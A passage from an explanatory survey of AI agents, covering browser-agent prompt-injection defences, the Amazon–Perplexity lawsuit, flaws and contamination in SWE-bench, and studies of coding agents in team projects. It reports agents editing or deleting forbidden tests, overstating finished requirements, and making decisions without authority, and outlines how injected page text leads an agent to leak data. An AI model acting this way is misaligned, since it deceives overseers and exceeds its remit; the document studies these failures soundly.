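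### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model on pages with planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. Chrome Unboxed, a site about Google's products, reports that Google trains the models behind its browser agent to detect and block injections. Such training makes failures rarer but doesn't guarantee that the agent will resist the next attack. It can also make an agent distrust the many legitimate instructions on web pages that it must follow to finish its task, such as a form's required date format or a checkout page's request for a code from an email.

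A filter is a separate program, often another model, that checks pages for attacks or checks the agent's actions before they take effect. It adds computing costs and delay, and when attacks are rare, even a low error rate can produce many more false alarms than correct ones. If one page in 10,000 contains an attack, and the filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. If each alarm pauses the agent and alerts the user, the user will soon learn to dismiss them.

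Limiting what an agent can reach can protect the user even when the model is fooled. In the tent example, the attacker could steal the private message only if the agent read the review, opened the mailbox and sent text to an outside site. Blocking any of these steps would have prevented the theft. Google restricts auto browse to sites and actions relevant to the task, and its password manager can sign the agent in without revealing the password to it. This keeps the password secret, but a fooled agent could still misuse the account once signed in. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent mode to refuse bank transfers.

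These limits reduce what the agent can do. Finding the cheapest eggs, for example, means visiting many shops, and someone or something has to decide which are relevant. If a model decides after reading the attacker's text, the attacker may be able to influence the decision.

Confirmation prompts can stop both actions caused by prompt injection and the agent's own mistakes. In Chrome, the agent may ask the user to take over to complete a payment, and it is designed to ask before it sends a message, submits a form or changes the user's data. Google warns on its help page that the agent could still make mistakes such as buying something without permission, and that users are responsible for its actions, including purchases.

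A confirmation is more dependable if the harness enforces it. ClawBench's software can block an order whatever the model does, but only because a person identified the final request in advance. A browser agent that works on any website must recognise a purchase itself, from the page or the request, and it can get that wrong.

The prompt also has to be accurate. Operator reported $19.68 for an order that cost $31.43, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. If it had asked Fowler to approve the purchase at the lower price, he would have found the error only by checking the page himself. Frequent prompts also take away much of the benefit of an agent. Google calls monitoring the most important protection, but a user who watches every step saves little time. A user who has to approve dozens of routine steps may not read the one that matters.

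Luitel (2026) argues in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that a record of the payment does not help when an agent buys something its user did not approve. Some organisations have decided that the risks outweigh the convenience for now. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The safeguards so far concern what a user lets an agent do, but a shop may also object to the agent. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to access its store, and it repeated this after Comet's agent, the Assistant, began shopping there. The dispute was mainly about whether the Assistant should identify itself. A browser sends each site a short description of itself, the *user-agent string*, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would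 reveal when the Assistant was active. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant while still admitting human shoppers.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) reports that the complaint compared Perplexity to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity had already accused Amazon of using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

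In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts until the case was decided. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. The court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes the technical steps. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

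Perplexity argued that the user was therefore the one accessing Amazon. When someone shops with Apple's Safari browser, nobody would claim that Apple has accessed the store, even if Safari fills in the address and card details. Perplexity also argued that customers had authorised the Assistant to use their accounts.

Amazon replied that Safari, unlike the Assistant, does not choose where to click. It noted that Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper", and argued that the access was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed that behaviour. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

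The judges sided with Perplexity. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which they read as meaning a person or a company, and they considered the Assistant only a tool. In their view, the user entered Amazon's computers with that tool, and Perplexity did not enter them by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. The Power Ventures court had assumed access without discussing it. Smith added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

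Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. This is the latest ruling in the case, which has returned to the district court.

The decision does not go as far as Rijo (2026), who concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, and left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. An agent like Operator, whose browser did not run on the user's machine, would raise that question more directly. The judges also left open who is liable in other kinds of lawsuit when an agent causes harm.

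The court also did not require any site to admit agents. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept, and Amazon has since used those terms. On 20 September it began to block Meta's Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, which are kept in secure storage.

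The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, it may be able to reopen the question of access, because the August decision depended on the court's understanding of how Comet works.

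## SWE-bench and the tests that replaced it

Unlike a browser agent, a coding agent can usually undo its mistakes, and it can check its work with the project's automated tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses such tests to grade models on tasks built from real bug reports, and it became the usual measure of how well models program. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the best-known version in February 2026 and withdrew its support for the successor later that year, after finding many tasks in both that a correct solution could fail.

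### From bug report to task

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, users can report a bug in an *issue*. A programmer who fixes the bug submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and then merge or reject. Pull requests often include new tests for the behaviour they change.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each pull request's tests before and after applying the fix, and dropped pull requests where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

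The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix, but not the new tests. When it finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests failed on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The *regression tests* passed on the old code and must still pass, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. A typical task has about 50 regression tests. The agent fails the task if any test in either group fails.

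One of the tasks, django-11451, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. According to the issue, the function that checks a login queries the database even when it has received no username. An agent might search the repository for the function's name, `authenticate`, and open the file that defines it. There it would find that, if the username is missing, the function looks for another field before querying the database, because some sites identify users by a field such as an email address. The agent could write a short script that calls the function without a username and counts the queries.

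The human fix consists of two lines, which make the function stop early:

```
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

The human programmer put them after the search for the other field. If an agent puts them at the top of the function, its script will show no queries, and a fail-to-pass test that counts queries will pass. But users of sites that pass an email address instead of a username will be unable to log in. Only a regression test that logs in this way would catch the mistake.

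Most tasks require more work than this one. The average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests, and the average human fix changes 33 lines.

### Finding, editing and running code

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model some files that a keyword search had picked from the repository. The model had to write its fix in a single reply, so it was not working as an agent. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

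Part of the difficulty was finding the right code. Even when the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of text, in almost half of the tasks it found none of the files that the human fix had changed. But Claude 2 still failed most tasks when the researchers gave it the right code. It resolved 4.8% of tasks when given exactly those files, and 5.9% when the files were cut down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side.

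One reason is that the model could not run code to test its changes. In a task from the documentation generator Sphinx, a model trained for the benchmark edited the correct function but wrote the change as if a certain setting were always on. Running the program once with the setting off would have exposed the error.

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) put the model in a ReAct loop, where it could search, edit and run code. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of the tasks as an agent, up from 1.31% with the keyword search.

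The researchers also tested how much the agent's commands mattered. Programmers can do almost everything in a *shell*, a text window for typing commands, but many shell commands have dozens of options, and some give no feedback when they change a file. SWE-agent adds a few simpler commands. Its search command lists at most 50 matches and prompts the agent to narrow the query if there are more. Its viewer shows 100 numbered lines of a file at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and then displays the result. If the edit introduces a syntax error, the harness discards it and shows the agent what went wrong.

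Yang and colleagues removed or changed these features one at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 simpler tasks.

| Interface | Tasks resolved |
| --- | --- |
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No worked demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits with syntax errors allowed | 15.0% |
| All earlier observations kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
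| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The demonstration made a difference of 1.7 points, or five of the 300 tasks, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence. The gap between the full interface and the plain shell is 21 tasks. Surprisingly, showing search matches one at a time, as many code editors do, worked worse than having no special search. Agents tended to step through every match until they ran out of money or context.

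Blocking syntax errors helped because one failed edit often led to another. An agent attempting an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. Even with better commands, about half of the failures on SWE-bench Lite were fixes that were wrong or too narrow, according to a classification by GPT-4o.

Newer models depend less on special commands. The SWE-bench website now has a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model gets an ordinary shell and a simple loop. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash resolved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the same minimal harness. SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task selection on which most developers came to report their scores.

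### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because the original benchmark contained tasks that were unclear or impossible. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

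The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that the model struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict because they required details of the human fix that a correct solution did not need. In pylint-4551, for example, the agent has to make a tool show Python's type hints in the diagrams it draws. The human programmer wrote a new function for this, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent's solution draws the diagrams correctly but has no function by that name, the tests fail with an import error before they check any diagrams.

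In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and covered features that the task description left out. For example, the issue in sympy-18199 is that a function for solving xⁿ ≡ a (mod p) misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

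### Contamination

OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. *Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, is hard to avoid here because both the benchmark and the projects it draws on are public.

The first sign was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

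OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced much of the issue and the exact line that the fix changed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

GPT-5.2 recalled the two-line Django fix from the task's ID and part of a sentence. OpenAI describes the model's answer as the exact human fix, but the model put the lines at the top of the function, where they would lock out users who log in by email. The answer still included a condition about the password that was not in the hint, which suggests that the model had seen the fix but did not remember it well enough to use it without reading the code.

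Such examples show that contamination exists, but not how much it raises scores. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, reordered and rewrote some of the code, and renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The code still behaved the same way. Three models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. A fourth lost 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks chosen because they showed the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the issues caused almost none. On one disguised task, the agent took 217 actions to reach the same fix it had reached in 37 on the original.

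Some of this loss probably does not come from memorised answers, since an experienced Django programmer would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in Django. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which is too few to rule out a small effect.

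*BenchChecker* (2026) removes the contaminated tasks instead. This lowered the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% (relative). On tasks that would take a person one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Contamination therefore seems to matter most on the hard tasks, which best distinguish the leading models.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI's audit. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified*, a page of developer-reported scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorised or guessed the hidden requirements, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic. The score may instead leave out some tasks. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on another coding benchmark, notes that Anthropic excluded problems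 with signs of memorisation from the main scores of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7.

### Tests that let wrong fixes pass

Overly strict or overly broad tests make scores too low, while weak tests, which a wrong fix can pass, make them too high. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for weak tests by having a language model write plausible but incorrect fixes for each task. Whenever one passed, a model wrote a new test to catch it. They also added tests for relevant lines of code that the old tests never ran.

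The researchers then regraded 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 19.78% of them failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found 169 wrongly accepted fixes in the same benchmark, some because of errors in the program that reads the test results.

In one example from Yu and colleagues, Django has to pass a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed. Those fixes would crash if someone set the password to a number.

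That is a real fault, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention passwords that are numbers. Someone applying OpenAI's criteria could object that the new test is too broad. The researchers had a model loosen tests that were tied too closely to the human fix, but people disagree about how much a programmer should work out without being told, and so about when a test is too weak or too broad. The 19.78% is best read as an estimate under a demanding standard.

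### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro (Deng and Da, 2025), which has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. Deng and Da kept part of the benchmark private, including tasks from commercial code, to limit contamination. People checked every task and added information where the issue alone was not enough.

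On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers examined each one and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

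The reviewers found the same kinds of flaws as before, including overly strict tests, requirements missing from the description, and weak tests. Some descriptions also pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the agents considered them the main problem in 4.1%.

If no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed many tasks the audit classed as broken. Weak tests account for some of these passes. In other cases, models probably inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them. OpenAI found less contamination than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete human fix word for word.

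OpenAI has a conflict of interest as an auditor, because these benchmarks rank its products against its competitors'. But anyone can look up its two examples from SWE-bench Verified, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions about weak tests. Yu and colleagues found that they could strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Pro about as often as those of SWE-bench Verified, so the tests had not improved even though the tasks were harder.

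### Why one fix's tests make a poor grader

These benchmarks select tasks where the old code fails at least one test and the human fix passes them all. This doesn't guarantee that the tests will accept other correct fixes or reject incorrect ones.

This was enough for the tests' original purpose. A programmer who adds tests to a pull request already has the fix, so the tests can call its new functions by name. If the pull request solves three problems, its tests should cover all three. They can also check details that contributors and maintainers settled in discussion but never added to the issue. And since the maintainers have only one proposed fix to judge, the tests don't need to catch mistakes that other programmers might make.

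One remedy is to write every requirement into the task description. That makes strict tests fair, but it also leaves the agent less to work out. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* shows a SWE-bench Pro description with about 6,000 characters and 39 names from the code. Few programmers receive such detailed requests. Senior SWE-Bench keeps its requests short and has an agent follow experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution. This prevents solutions from failing over a function's name, but different solutions face different tests, and the agent can make mistakes when writing them.

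In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers write the grading criteria. A solution earns points for each criterion it meets and scores zero if it fails an essential one. The criteria cover design as well as correctness, so the score better reflects whether maintainers would accept the change. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

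ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids the problem of unstated requirements by giving the agent a working program to reproduce. As Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains, the agent can run the program and read its documentation, but cannot read its code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The tests check only behaviour, which the agent can observe by running the program, so it can choose any function names. But programmers rarely have to rebuild finished programs, and the 200 tasks include well-known ones such as SQLite, whose source code is public.

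### SWE-bench Science

A wrong fix to scientific software can be especially hard to notice because the program may still run and produce a believable number. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 119 tasks from 98 repositories in 20 fields. One task concerns a program that tests whether sets of regions in a genome overlap more than chance would predict. The program has to count every region in a database, but it could stop counting when it reached the end of the file being compared with the database. It then reported wrong statistics without warning.

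Xu and colleagues wrote new tests instead of relying on those in the pull requests. The agent can see and run some of them. The others are hidden and change the conditions, for example by using different units, boundary values or input orders, to catch fixes that work only for the visible example.

The best agent in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed every hidden test in 47.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed with 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 40.3%. Opus 5 scored 96.6% on the visible tests, so an agent or user who relied on those would have been far too confident. The researchers attributed 24 of its failures to a wrong or incomplete scientific concept, 21 to a repair that left other parts of the program inconsistent, and 11 to a fix that did not extend to new conditions.

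To test whether supplying missing knowledge helps, Xu and colleagues ran two models on 91 of the tasks with and without scientific guidance, such as equations, excerpts from papers and expert advice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the guidance and 15 without it. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with guidance, solving 29 tasks instead of 33. After reading its runs, the researchers suggest that it sometimes settled too early on the explanation it had been given.

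These differences may be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 tasks only without guidance and 8 only with it. If guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as DeepSeek's 9 to 3 would occur about one time in seven. The experiment provides little evidence that guidance helps weak models and hinders strong ones.

The August results also no longer show how well the best agents perform. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a different test, in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve scientific programs that already worked. Opus 5.5, a newer model, beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks. Improving a working program differs from finding a hidden scientific error, so we can't tell from this result how Opus 5.5 would do on SWE-bench Science.

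### What private tasks solve and what they cost

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on private code that the company licensed from other businesses, so models cannot have memorised the solutions. Its tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. In September the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% of them. Scores on public benchmarks exceed 80%, but the tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to contamination.

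Such tasks are expensive, and Real-SWE has only ten. Each agent attempted every task eight times, which makes the result for each task more reliable, but a single task still accounts for ten percentage points of the score. Long tasks are also expensive, even when they are public. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and an average attempt uses 27 million tokens. SWE-bench, by contrast, has 2,294 tasks because its designers could collect them automatically.

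Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since running a commercial model on a task normally means sending the task to the model's developer. A private test can still be too strict, too broad or too weak, just as a public one can, and outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI could show what was wrong with pylint-4551 because the issue, the tests and the human fix were all public.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard should be trusted without a record of its audits. The record should list the hidden requirements that the tests assume and the checks for leaked solutions. It should also give a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The owner of a private benchmark could publish audit results and a second score without revealing the tasks, but a list of hidden requirements would reveal part of them.

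## Coding agents in working software projects

Even if a benchmark's tests accepted every correct fix and rejected every wrong one, they would check only what the code does. A project's maintainers also have to read the code, keep it consistent with the rest of the codebase and change it again years later, so they refuse some changes that work. In a company, difficulty often starts before any code is written, because nobody has described in one place what the change should do.

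### What maintainers thought of passing fixes

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether maintainers would accept fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The agents ran on GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

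The maintainers reviewed the pull requests on GitHub, as they normally do. They either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written the code. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks on such old code, so METR told them that the fixes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

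Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so a rejection does not always mean a fix is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the human fixes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's fixes for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the pass rate on the benchmark's tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged its fix on about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. METR's summary is that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing fixes.

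The adjustment is rough because it rests on only 47 human fixes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly lie between about 55% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. The human fixes may also have had an advantage, since they had already been reviewed once and a maintainer might have recognised them.

METR counted every fix that failed the tests as refused. This seems harsh given OpenAI's findings about those tests, but it probably made little difference here. Maintainers looked at 31 failed fixes for 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one task.

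The maintainers rejected fixes that had passed the tests for three main reasons: the fix did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could catch many faults of the first two kinds, as Yu and colleagues showed when they strengthened the benchmark, but tests of behaviour cannot catch poor code quality.

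Maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing fixes that did not solve the problem. They accepted hardly any more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although code quality was the only remaining obstacle on many more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

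The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether the differences reflect the projects' standards or those of the individual reviewers.

Each agent in METR's study had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the results do not cover the agents of late 2026. Maintainers' standards may still be hard to meet, since the best agent on FrontierCode 2.0, whose criteria maintainers write, scored below 50%.

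The study also cannot establish whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Suppose a project already has a function for reading dates, and an agent writes a second one as part of its fix. All the tests pass. A year later someone corrects a bug in the first function, but the same bug stays in the second because nobody remembers that function exists. A maintainer who rejects the agent's fix is trying to avoid this kind of maintenance problem.

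Human contributors learn a project's conventions from the code and from comments on their earlier pull requests. These conventions might include reusing existing functions, adding no new dependencies, or keeping old function names working for a while after a change. Issues rarely mention them because the people who write issues take them for granted. An agent that starts every task with an empty context has to infer them from the code each time.

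METR's second measure suggests that maintainers were objecting to more than style. The maintainers also estimated how close each pull request was to something they could merge. About 85% of the human fixes were at least 80% of the way there, so most of the human fixes they refused needed only small changes. When METR counted an agent's fix as successful if it reached the same 80% mark, the agents' scores were still only about half of their benchmark scores, so many of their fixes needed more than small changes.

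There is some evidence that agents' code is a better basis for later work than the maintainers' complaints suggest. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, in 140 open-source projects. Agents' code that someone had checked and found correct was nearly as good a base for later requests as human code. But agents did the later work too, so the result does not show how easily a person could build on the same code.

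### Requirements scattered across a company

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to first find out what to build, whereas a SWE-bench task comes with an issue that describes the problem. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real open-source projects, covering 11 programming languages. For each assignment, the agent joins a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. The colleagues have different responsibilities and know only part of what the agent needs.

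*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes assignments for coding agents that start with a handover text of about 200 words. The agent can also consult a project board, documents, chat logs and old pull requests. On average, six colleagues hold the decisive requirements, and some of the evidence conflicts. Within eight hours, the agent has to ask questions, resolve the contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solution adds an average of nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files, far more than a typical SWE-bench fix.

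| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment.

The first column counts individual tests, while an assignment counts as completed only if all its tests pass. If every assignment had ten requirements with ten tests each, an agent that implemented six requirements perfectly and missed four in each assignment would pass 60% of the tests but complete no assignments. If it improved and missed only two, it would pass 80% and still complete none.

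Lei and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Both models passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests, which took GPT-6 Astra to nearly 79%, but they completed the same number of assignments as before. They completed so few that the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, the result makes it unlikely that asking too few questions was the only obstacle.

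The agents would have completed even fewer assignments if their failures had been independent. An agent with a 63% chance of passing each of 20 tests would then pass them all about once in 10,000 attempts.

Flawed tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench could also explain part of the low completion rate, because a single flawed test can make an assignment impossible to complete. The share of tests passed is much less sensitive to this problem, but it overstates how useful the work is to someone who wants to release it without going through it again.

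Other tests show the same split on smaller jobs. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the payments company Stripe, which had coding agents connect software to its payment system. The agents averaged a score of 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Where the requirements got lost

Lei et al. traced individual requirements through the runs of Claude Opus 5.5. On average, 93% of the model's first questions about an item on the project board went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One cause was that it never asked again in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Cornelißen reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sent an average of zero messages and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

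Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that Opus 5.5 had learned about but not implemented correctly. In 49 runs, it stopped before finishing the assignment.

These explanations are less certain than the scores. GPT-6 Astra classified the agents' behaviour, and Lei and colleagues call the links between behaviour and results exploratory. Real colleagues might also behave differently from simulated ones, for example by ignoring a message or mentioning something important that the agent had not asked about.

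Agents have similar trouble when they have a written record to consult instead of colleagues. In *Take It From Here* (Chen, 2026), agents took over a project with the full history of earlier conversations about it, and had to work out which old requirements still applied. Across six combinations of model and harness, they fully delivered the requested change in 4.95% of attempts on 37 tasks. When they were given the correct requirements, the rate was 8.11%.

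In that second condition, 96.40% of the resulting programs could be built and 90.99% passed the regression tests, but only 9.01% passed the tests for the requested change. The agents rarely broke existing features, but a developer who saw the program start and the old tests pass would have learned almost nothing about whether the new feature worked.

Agents can also work poorly together. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents exchanged messages while each agent added a different feature to the same software library. Their success rate was on average 30% lower than when one agent added both features. Their messages were often vague or badly timed, and agents broke commitments to each other. The benchmark dates from January 2026, so newer agents may coordinate better.

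Project work also involves decisions that belong to someone else. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of 100 office tasks among simulated coworkers, found that agents could do the work but often made decisions, made promises or passed on information without authority. In a software project, an agent might promise a customer a release date or settle a disputed requirement that a manager should have decided, and tests of the code would not reveal either mistake.

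### Who decides that the work is finished

When an agent hands over its work, other people rely on its account of what it did. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests, so the tests themselves were not always reliable evidence.

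The false reports matter more when later work builds on the code. The ten agents that Gupta tested completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but 51% of those given in chains. An agent typically declared a request done once its own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake. The next request then started from broken code and was about twice as likely to fail, and the agents rarely found the mistake later.

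More careful self-review would not have helped much. When Gupta asked the agents whether an implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But a single outside message that a request had failed, followed by one round of repairs, raised the completion rate in chains from 51% to 59%, and repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that coding agents can replace human reviewers, and cites the steep rise in SWE-bench scores as part of its evidence. But those scores measure whether fixes pass tests, and METR's maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Reviewers have to notice what the tests miss, and Gupta's experiment suggests that agents are bad at this when they have only the code. The case for agents as reviewers is stronger where they can run independent tests,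 because they don't have to rely on their judgment alone.

### Whether agents save developers time
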